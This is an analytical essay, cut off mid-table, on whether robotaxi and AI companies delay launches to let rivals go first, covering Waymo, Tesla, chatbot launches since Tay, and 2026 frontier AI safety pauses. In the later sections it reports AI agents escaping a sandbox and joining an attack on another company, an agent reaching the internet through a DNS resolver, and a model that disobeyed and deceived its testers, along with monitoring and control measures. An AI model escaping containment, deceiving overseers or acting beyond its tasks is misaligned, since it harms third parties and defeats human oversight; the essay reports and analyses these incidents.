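Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles and Tesla took about a year and a half, but the difference may not come from going second. Waymo spent most of those ten years on research, and Tesla hasn't explained whether its total includes miles with a human supervisor. Tesla also grew mostly in states with few restrictions. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk declared victory in October 2026 after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, though Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

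Waymo's size has also caused it problems. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, both opened investigations. NHTSA is also investigating reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026).

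Waymo's biggest problem in 2026 was on freeways. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that the company paused freeway rides in May and recalled more than 3,800 cars in June, after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones. A recall of this kind is usually a software update. Waymo later resumed the rides, but in early November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

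On 11 November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways until it could show that its cars handled such situations safely. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering its whole fleet. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that some cars entered closed lanes even after a software update meant to make this less likely.

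Waymo points to its overall record, which it calculates as 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Even if correct, these figures are weak evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction zones, because most of its miles come from ordinary streets and it only opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

Waymo's troubles don't seem to have slowed its rivals' launches. In early December, Tesla announced that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, would start carrying passengers in Miami on 10 December. Zoox has put its cars on Uber's app in Las Vegas.

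Politicians and regulators have spread the consequences of one company's crash more widely than investors or rivals have. In July 2026 federal officials urged all developers to stop their cars from interfering with police and ambulances, as Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported. They were also working on general rules for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In November, a 3–3 split in Washington's city council over a proposal for driverless testing permits stalled Waymo's launch there. Measures like these delay every company that wants to enter, so they don't by themselves create a waiting game.

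Cars without steering wheels are a closer example of the problem of being a regulator's first case. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that Zoox sought federal permission for its vehicles and got it in July 2026, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab already met federal standards, and it began commercial service in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). Tesla chose a quicker route, with more risk of trouble later, instead of waiting for Zoox to go through the approval process first.

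### What rivals learn from crash reports

A company can learn from a rival's crash only if it finds out what happened, and companies rarely volunteer this. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports interviews with twelve employees of driverless car companies who work with safety data. They tended to see safety knowledge as a competitive edge rather than something to share for the public good. If every company keeps its failures to itself, its rivals have little to learn by waiting.

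Since 2014, California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes, and it publishes the reports. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analyzed 168 of them, from 2014 to 2019, and found that the driverless car was stopped in 41 percent of the crashes and slowing down in another 10 percent. Any rival could learn that other drivers often hit cautious driverless cars. The study also calculated 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise. It warns against treating these rates as the true safety of the software, because human operators sometimes intervened. But competitors could still have seen a large difference between the two companies years before Cruise's downfall.

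The federal government has required crash reports since 2021. Under the current version of the rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a serious crash if its automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag opened, or a vehicle was towed. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly. The deadline for the most urgent reports used to be one day (Mayer Brown, 2025).

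NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies can ask it to keep confidential the three details a rival's engineers would most want: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without them, a rival may know that a car hit a cyclist at a junction but not why, or whether its own car would have done the same.

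The order also covers only physical impacts. None of the Waymos that entered closed lanes near Burlingame hit anything, so the incident didn't require a crash report. The recall filings were more useful to competitors because they describe the fault and the attempted repair.

Crash reports are also only as reliable as the companies that write them. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 because the company's reports on the San Francisco crash had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Consumer Reports complained that the 2025 order did little about underreporting. A rival that relied on Cruise's first account would have learned the wrong lesson, because the pulling-over maneuver was what it most needed to check in its own cars.

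Even with complete reports, rivals would learn only slowly whether a driverless fleet was safer than human drivers. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that was just as dangerous would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatal accident, so a fleet would need roughly that many miles without one before a rival could be confident that it was safer. At 10 million miles, the equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 90 percent chance of having had no fatal accidents. Waymo passed 200 million miles only in 2026, after more than 15 years of work. A company that waited for a competitor to prove the technology safe would have missed the industry's first 15 years.

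Companies can learn faster from common problems, such as minor crashes and blocked ambulances, but they need to know how far their rivals have driven. NHTSA has considered requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven, according to Mondaq. Anyone could then compare crash rates between companies. This would help regulators and passengers, but it would also give companies more information before they launch, which would slightly strengthen the case for going second.

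## Why did large companies hold back chatbots, and what ended the wait?

A company that has trained a language model can put a chatbot online within weeks, and the public can see almost at once how it behaves. A company can therefore let a rival go first without falling far behind, which would be harder with new drugs or driverless cars because they take years to test. By 2022 several large companies had chatbots that they mostly kept in-house. OpenAI, a much smaller company, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within four months Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all launched chatbots too.

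Large companies' delay in releasing chatbots is probably the best-known episode that looks like a waiting game. Google fits that description best, but it behaved more like a cautious incumbent than a firm hoping a rival would go first.

### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was an experimental chatbot for young Americans that learned from what people wrote to it. Users soon got it to post racist messages and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology, which Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

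Tay probably explains little of the more than six years between its release and ChatGPT's. Facebook opened its Messenger app to other companies' chatbots less than three weeks after Tay came down. Microsoft launched another chatbot, Zo, before the end of the year, with tighter limits on what it would discuss. The main obstacle was that nobody had a good enough product. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, only in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write passably on almost any subject, followed in 2020.

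Meta opened a public demonstration of its language model Galactica on 15 November 2022, presenting it as a tool for scientists that could summarize research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists quickly got it to produce confident-sounding nonsense with invented references, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

Galactica shows how a rival reacted to a public failure, though it isn't an example of a company waiting, because Meta had gone first. ChatGPT also made up facts and references, so Galactica's failure gave OpenAI a new reason to hold ChatGPT back. OpenAI still launched it 13 days after Galactica was taken down.

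Meta became more careful after its failure. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose by releasing systems that make things up. In February Meta offered its next language model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers, although someone leaked it within about a week. Meta didn't launch a general assistant for consumers until September. Its rivals didn't slow down, and neither did Uber's or Cruise's after those companies failed.

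### What Google kept inside

Google showed a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to let outsiders use it. Executives refused, at least once because they thought the chatbot fell short of Google's safety and fairness standards. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. In August 2022 Google let some members of the public try LaMDA, but only in structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

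About a week after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. According to CNBC's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said mistakes would harm Google more because people have to trust its answers. Another executive, James Manyika, had publicly stressed the risks of AI on 5 December (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

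Google's search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022. If a chatbot scandal had damaged trust in search enough to reduce that revenue by 1 percent, Google would have lost about $1.6 billion in a year. OpenAI's total revenue for 2022 was reportedly about $28 million. We would expect this contrast between an established company and a newcomer in a war of attrition.

The remarks are good evidence of fear, although employees were suggesting that their bosses had been too slow, and caution is a more flattering explanation. But Google's leaders kept giving this explanation when it was no longer flattering. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said the company had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they "say dumb things". He also said Google had underinvested and hadn't taken the transformer seriously enough,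 so fear wasn't the only cause.

Whether the product was ready is less clear. Dean told employees that the technology wasn't yet good enough for a broad release. According to NDTV, Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, and that in 2022 it wasn't good enough for people to accept it from Google. So the same chatbot might have been ready for a startup to release but not for Google. Bard, the chatbot Google eventually launched, first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which suggests Google already had most of what it needed.

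Google also had commercial reasons to hold back. A chatbot's answer could replace the results page where Google sells advertisements. Chatbot answers were also expensive to produce. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google might have delayed for these reasons even if it had not feared a scandal.

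Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the strongest evidence that it hadn't been waiting for a rival to launch first. If it had been, ChatGPT's launch should have come as a relief. Instead, the company came under intense internal pressure, which the press called a "code red" and Pichai later confirmed, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Google may have wanted to follow and then found that following was worth less than it had thought, but none of the executives' remarks suggest they wanted another company to test the market for them.

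### Claude in 2022

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also had a language model before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The general launch came on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT's.

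Anthropic therefore linked its timing to what rivals had released, which Google's executives never did. Its stated fear was that safety research on powerful models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it said little about embarrassing itself. Releasing Claude first might have set off a race, but once ChatGPT had started one, releasing Claude could do much less additional harm of this kind.

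This can make following better than leading, as in an ordinary waiting game, but only for a company that cares about the harm a race does to other people. This motive doesn't depend on learning from a rival's mistakes, so the company would launch just as readily after a rival's success as after its failure.

Anthropic published its account six days before Claude's general launch, when it had an interest in appearing restrained. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, describes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and employees the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the critic, Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the critic is right, Anthropic held back only while other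 companies were ahead.

The table applies the three signs of waiting to each company.

| | Was the product ready? | Did fear of a public failure hold it back? | Did it launch soon after a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, after Tay | No | Little sign of it | No |
| Meta, after Galactica | Partly | Probably | No, ten months after ChatGPT |
| Google, with LaMDA | Partly | Yes, among other reasons | Yes, 16 weeks after ChatGPT |
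| Anthropic, with Claude | Probably | No, it feared starting a race | Yes, 15 weeks after ChatGPT |

### How the wait ended

OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT to get ahead of rivals, not because it had grown tired of waiting. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives told employees in mid-November 2022 to get a chatbot out in about two weeks, because they worried that rivals would release chatbots before OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was ready. OpenAI therefore acted like a firm in a preemption game, so there was no long standoff, even though Google saw more to lose than to gain by leading.

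ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft showed a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. Bard's promotional material wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent on 8 February, erasing about $100 billion of its market value. Fortune (2023) describes the fall as investors punishing Alphabet for the error.

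Some of the fall in Google's share price probably reflected worry about Microsoft, since investors already feared that chatbots would take customers from Google's search engine. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained mistakes, including wrong figures from a company's financial report, but Microsoft's shares didn't fall in the same way. In car recalls, the first company to announce a problem loses the most, but Google launched its chatbot months after OpenAI and lost far more over one wrong sentence than OpenAI had over many errors, because it had a search business to protect.

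Bing's own scandal came a week later. Its chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay after a similar scandal, but this time it kept the product running. It limited conversations to five exchanges and began to relax the limit within days. In early March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, less than five weeks after the Sydney conversations appeared, so it hadn't treated Bing's scandal as a reason to wait.

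### Safety, demand or mild blame?

Google could have learned from ChatGPT that chatbots were safer than it had thought, that more people wanted one, or that the public would forgive their mistakes. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a follower learns about safety, but that is the least plausible of the three explanations here. Google already knew that language models invent facts. Gizmodo reported that Dean told employees some of the models already available would "make stuff up", and ChatGPT did this constantly. A few months of use also couldn't have revealed harms that take years to appear.

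The main surprise was the demand for chatbots. Dean acknowledged in December that they meet "a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022). By the end of January, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users.

News like this can end a delay without making a launch any less risky. Suppose Google expected an immediate launch to cost it $3 billion in damage to its reputation, and six more months of work would halve that loss. Waiting would save $1.5 billion, so Google should wait if waiting is free. But if six months without a chatbot would cost it 1 percent of a year's search revenue, or $1.6 billion, it should launch at once.

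ChatGPT also showed that people could forgive a chatbot's mistakes. It had the same fault as Galactica and came out 15 days later, but OpenAI called it a research preview and warned that it could be wrong, whereas Meta had offered Galactica as an aid to science. Google seems to have noticed, since it labeled Bard an experiment and made people join a waiting list. ChatGPT's launch gave Google useful information, though more about how to present an unreliable product than about how to improve its reliability.

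But Google couldn't assume the public would be as kind to it as to OpenAI, and the fall in its share price suggested the public would be less kind. Google launched anyway, which is the main reason to think demand mattered more than the prospect of mild blame. The two are hard to separate completely, since people also forgive a popular product more readily.

### What later failures cost

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of historical figures with implausible ethnicities, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. On 22 February Google stopped it from generating pictures of people, and the following Monday Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value, a fall of more than 4 percent. Google restored the feature in August, at first for paying customers. That month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with few restrictions.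 Other rivals had kept their image generators running.

Grok has caused more scandal than any other large chatbot, and it shows how little some failures harm the company responsible. In July 2025 it praised Hitler on X, much as Microsoft's chatbot Tay had on the same site nine years earlier. Microsoft shut Tay down, but xAI launched Grok 4 the day after Grok's posts. The following week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

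In January 2026 Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Investors were not deterred, and xAI announced that same month that it had raised $20 billion. The company may still have to pay fines and damages, which can take years to arrive.

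Apple has been far more cautious. In June 2024 it promised a version of its assistant, Siri, that could draw on a user's messages and act inside apps, and in March 2025 it postponed it because it wasn't reliable enough. Apple had advertised a product it couldn't yet build, rather than holding back a finished one. Still, it benefited from being late, because it could choose among models that other companies had already spent many billions developing. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power the new Siri, in a deal reportedly worth about $1 billion a year.

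Character.AI suffered the heaviest penalty. De Freitas and Shazeer opened its service in September 2022, before ChatGPT, and let users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself sued the company, and other families followed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). According to the company, a buyer won its platform at auction in December for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval.

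The lawsuits may not explain the whole collapse, because the company had also lost its founders. They had returned to Google in August 2024, two months before the first of these lawsuits, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The founders, who had been too impatient to wait at Google, therefore did very well out of going first, while the company they left faced the consequences. Penalties will do little to make decision-makers wait if they come after those people have been paid.

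Some rivals became more careful with children. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. But both had their own problems to respond to. A family had sued OpenAI over a teenager's death in August 2025, and Meta had faced a scandal over its rules for chatbots talking to children. xAI released a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, during the Character.AI litigation.

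A company that held back to learn from Character.AI would also have had to wait 25 months after the service opened to see the first of these lawsuits. By then every large developer had launched a chatbot, and a company that watched for six months would have seen only a popular product.

### One week behind a rival

Since 2023 the leading developers have released new models every few months, so they don't appear to be waiting for one another. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on how quickly models lose revenue first appeared in January 2026, also modeled these releases and concluded that the developers are in a preemption game.

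A dataset of weekly sales on OpenRouter, reconstructed from 437 archived copies of its pages and its official data, covers 451 products from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. It also includes prices, release dates and benchmark scores. Estimates from these data imply that buyers concentrate on the best model. When three leading developers are level, each has 27 percent of the market. If one moves slightly ahead, its share rises to 46 percent, and if it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 percent. A developer therefore gains more from pulling ahead than it loses from slipping back, so it prefers a jump in quality to exactly keeping pace.

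In their release game, two developers each decide every month whether to pay a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or let their current model age. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a release at between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the frontier developers' combined annual revenue. The table shows the outcomes at different costs.

| Cost of a release (percent of annual revenue) | Releases per developer per year | Typical time since the rival's last release |
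|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 month |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 2 months |
| 1 to 3 | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5 months |

When the model has a stable pattern, the two developers take turns in the lead and never release in the same month. Higher costs lengthen the gaps between releases, even though both developers pay the same amount and neither fears going first, so a long gap after a rival's release is poor evidence of a waiting game. The cost in the model is meant to include evaluation and safety work, but the estimate is based on the price of training runs, so we can't tell from it how much safety testing slows releases.

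The actual gaps were shorter than those in the model. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, so it led in sales, though it was not necessarily the first to release. It launched 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that part of the data, and its median launch came one week after a rival's.

Some of this could be coincidence. Rivals released the other 22 versions over those 116 weeks, about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had ignored them when picking its dates, the median gap would have been between three and four weeks. With only eight releases and dates rounded to the week, a median as short as one week could arise by chance between one time in 30 and one time in four. Such a short median is even more likely if the whole industry favors certain times of year.

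If the pattern is real, it has features of both following and racing. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so Anthropic must have had its models nearly finished when the rivals launched. A nearly finished product and a launch soon after a rival's are two of the three signs of waiting. But a week is too short to learn much about whether a rival's model is safe, and a company worried about blame would probably want to see more of the public's reaction. A simpler explanation would be that a developer losing customers to a new model hurries to release its own.

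The model can't be used to test the alternative, because it leaves out accidents, liability and learning from a rival's failure, so a developer in it never has a safety reason to prefer going second. The sales data can't settle the question either, because they begin when an AI model goes on sale and don't record when it was finished. If two AI models are released a week apart, the data look the same whether the second developer rushed its testing or had been ready for months and was waiting for someone else to go first.

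## Are frontier AI developers' safety delays a form of waiting?

An AI model's release date can't show whether its developer was waiting for a rival, but the company's own statements sometimes can. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained several delays, and few of them look like waiting. Most followed an accident or a bad test result inside the company, and the company then worked on the problem. Some delayed training instead of release, and waiting for a rival to launch doesn't make a company's own training safer.

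| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | Indefinitely | Strong hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Its agents had attacked another company |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents in July |
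| September | OpenAI | Training and running its most capable models | 11 days | An agent had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled | It disobeyed and deceived its testers |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters weren't good enough |
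| November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

### Escaped agents and a canceled model

In early April Anthropic said it would not release its new Mythos model to the public because of what it could do. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws during internal testing. Anthropic gave it to selected partners, including companies that maintain widely used software, so they could repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

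OpenAI's delays began with an accident. In July, thousands of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test sandbox, a computer environment walled off from the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that hundreds of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down.

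OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. In a separate post, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. It had also found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest danger level in its safety framework. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

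On 20 September another agent reached the internet without permission. It found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and said it would resume training once it had closed the gap and attacked its own system again to look for others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

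Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within about a week of the escape.

OpenAI cancelled one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in testing, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after that report and two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

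On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well it does what people intend), and that no incident prompted the decision.

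The essay also covered release and internal use, and news reports tended to conflate these with pretraining. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to the model's release. The pause in general release has no set end date and will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

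### Accidents, pressure or real concern?

Accidents are the best explanation for the training pauses in the summer and September. Both of OpenAI's pauses began soon after agents had escaped, and it made ending the second conditional on a repair. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work. A company waiting for a rival would have sent its engineers back when the rival launched, whether or not they had finished.

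These accidents also happened before release, a possibility the models of waiting leave out. An agent can attack another company during a test whether its developer plans to launch first or last. OpenAI would not have avoided the Hugging Face attack by launching second. A developer can still learn from a rival's escape if the rival publishes the details, as OpenAI did with the DNS gap, but it doesn't have to delay a launch to use them.

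The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like unreadiness. Few customers would want an agent that ignores instructions and misleads them about what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the model even if it didn't expect a scandal. When a model works unsupervised, whether it is safe is nearly the same question as whether it works, which wasn't true of earlier products.

OpenAI's delay probably ended because it had a better model, since it released a different version from the one it had held back. It did launch the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, close to a rival's release, which is one of the signs of waiting. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Astra second, behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2.

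Political pressure could explain some of the timing. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's slowdown in August. The Sanders post embedded in its article is dated 10 August, after OpenAI had paused training in late July, so the threat may have affected what OpenAI announced on 18 August but probably didn't cause the pause. Anthropic announced its delay less than a month after elections in which AI had been a major issue, in an essay that also proposed new federal legislation. A company that expects the law to slow everyone down soon loses less by slowing down early, and may get a say in how the law works. This could have made the delay more attractive to Anthropic, though nothing in the essay shows that it did.

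Fear of being the firm behind a public disaster is harder to rule out. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public over the summer, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November, when a scandal would have been very expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

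Still, this fear produces a waiting game only if a rival's launch reduces it, and there is little sign of that here. The closest evidence is that OpenAI disclosed its first training pause on 18 August and Anthropic disclosed its own about two weeks later, although the incidents behind Anthropic's pause dated from July. This resembles the clusters of car recalls, in which the companies that follow suffer less. But Anthropic may simply have needed that time to investigate and write its report.

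Sincere concern probably also played a part, because some of the precautions take substantial resources and most customers will never see them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. But accidents inside these companies now make the news, so internal precautions also protect their reputations. Outsiders therefore can't separate the two motives by looking at the resources the companies committed.

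The developers' requests of each other are more revealing. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing forward at all costs absurd. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he also hopes the whole industry will slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to control the pace of every frontier developer. A firm in a waiting game wants its rival to launch, so it has no reason to ask the government to hold that rival back. Firms in a race to the bottom do have a reason, because common limits would leave all of them better off. However, asking for limits commits a developer to little, and rules can also favor a leading company if smaller competitors find them harder to meet.

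The restricted release of Mythos comes closest to waiting. OpenAI says its president, Greg Brockman, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. Keeping a model like Mythos from the public helps only while that period lasts. Once any developer sells a comparable model to everyone, a company that still holds back loses sales and protects far fewer people, so it has good reason to follow. Anthropic gave a similar reason for releasing the first Claude after ChatGPT. But unlike a firm in an ordinary waiting game, which wants a rival to go first, a company that holds back for safety hopes none will.

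### What rivals and investors did

Within hours of Anthropic's November essay, OpenAI responded with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A shared limit would remove much of that disadvantage, but a company that copied Anthropic's delay would still face it.

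Amodei hopes that rivals will follow for another reason, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, the first company to be careful benefits, so firms should hurry to announce precautions rather than wait for others to go first.

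Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this makes others race too. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. So the leading company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices, but also puts the most pressure on them to move faster.

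Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement of the delay, according to Nolan. That is a gain of about $70 billion if the company was worth about a trillion dollars, the size of listing the press had expected. In 2025 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company could improve safety practices across the industry if it showed that it could restrain itself without economic harm, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The rise in share price looks like the result he was hoping for.

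This evidence covers only one morning's trading, though. Rumors had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have bought shares because of them. Others may have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

The delay does seem short when measured by its effect on dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled Anthropic's steps. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, and whatever its staff discover in the meantime will go into the later model.

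Anthropic plans a step that sounds smaller but may do more. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in Lifland's model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

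The pretraining delay may hurt Anthropic's sales more than it improves safety. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier version loses half of its revenue share in twelve weeks. If that rate holds and Anthropic's next model reaches customers six weeks late, the model it replaces would lose about 29 percent of its remaining share in those six weeks, though the company may be able to launch other models in between. A delay can hurt a business without holding back dangerous capabilities by much, so the size of the commercial loss is a poor measure of the safety benefit.

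### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, documents that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic said in October 2024 that its framework required the company to adopt stricter security and deployment standards when a model reached certain thresholds. Several frameworks allow the developer to relax its safeguards if its competitors are less careful. The table compares four of them by date, because companies revise them often. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework again.

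| Framework | What competitors have to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
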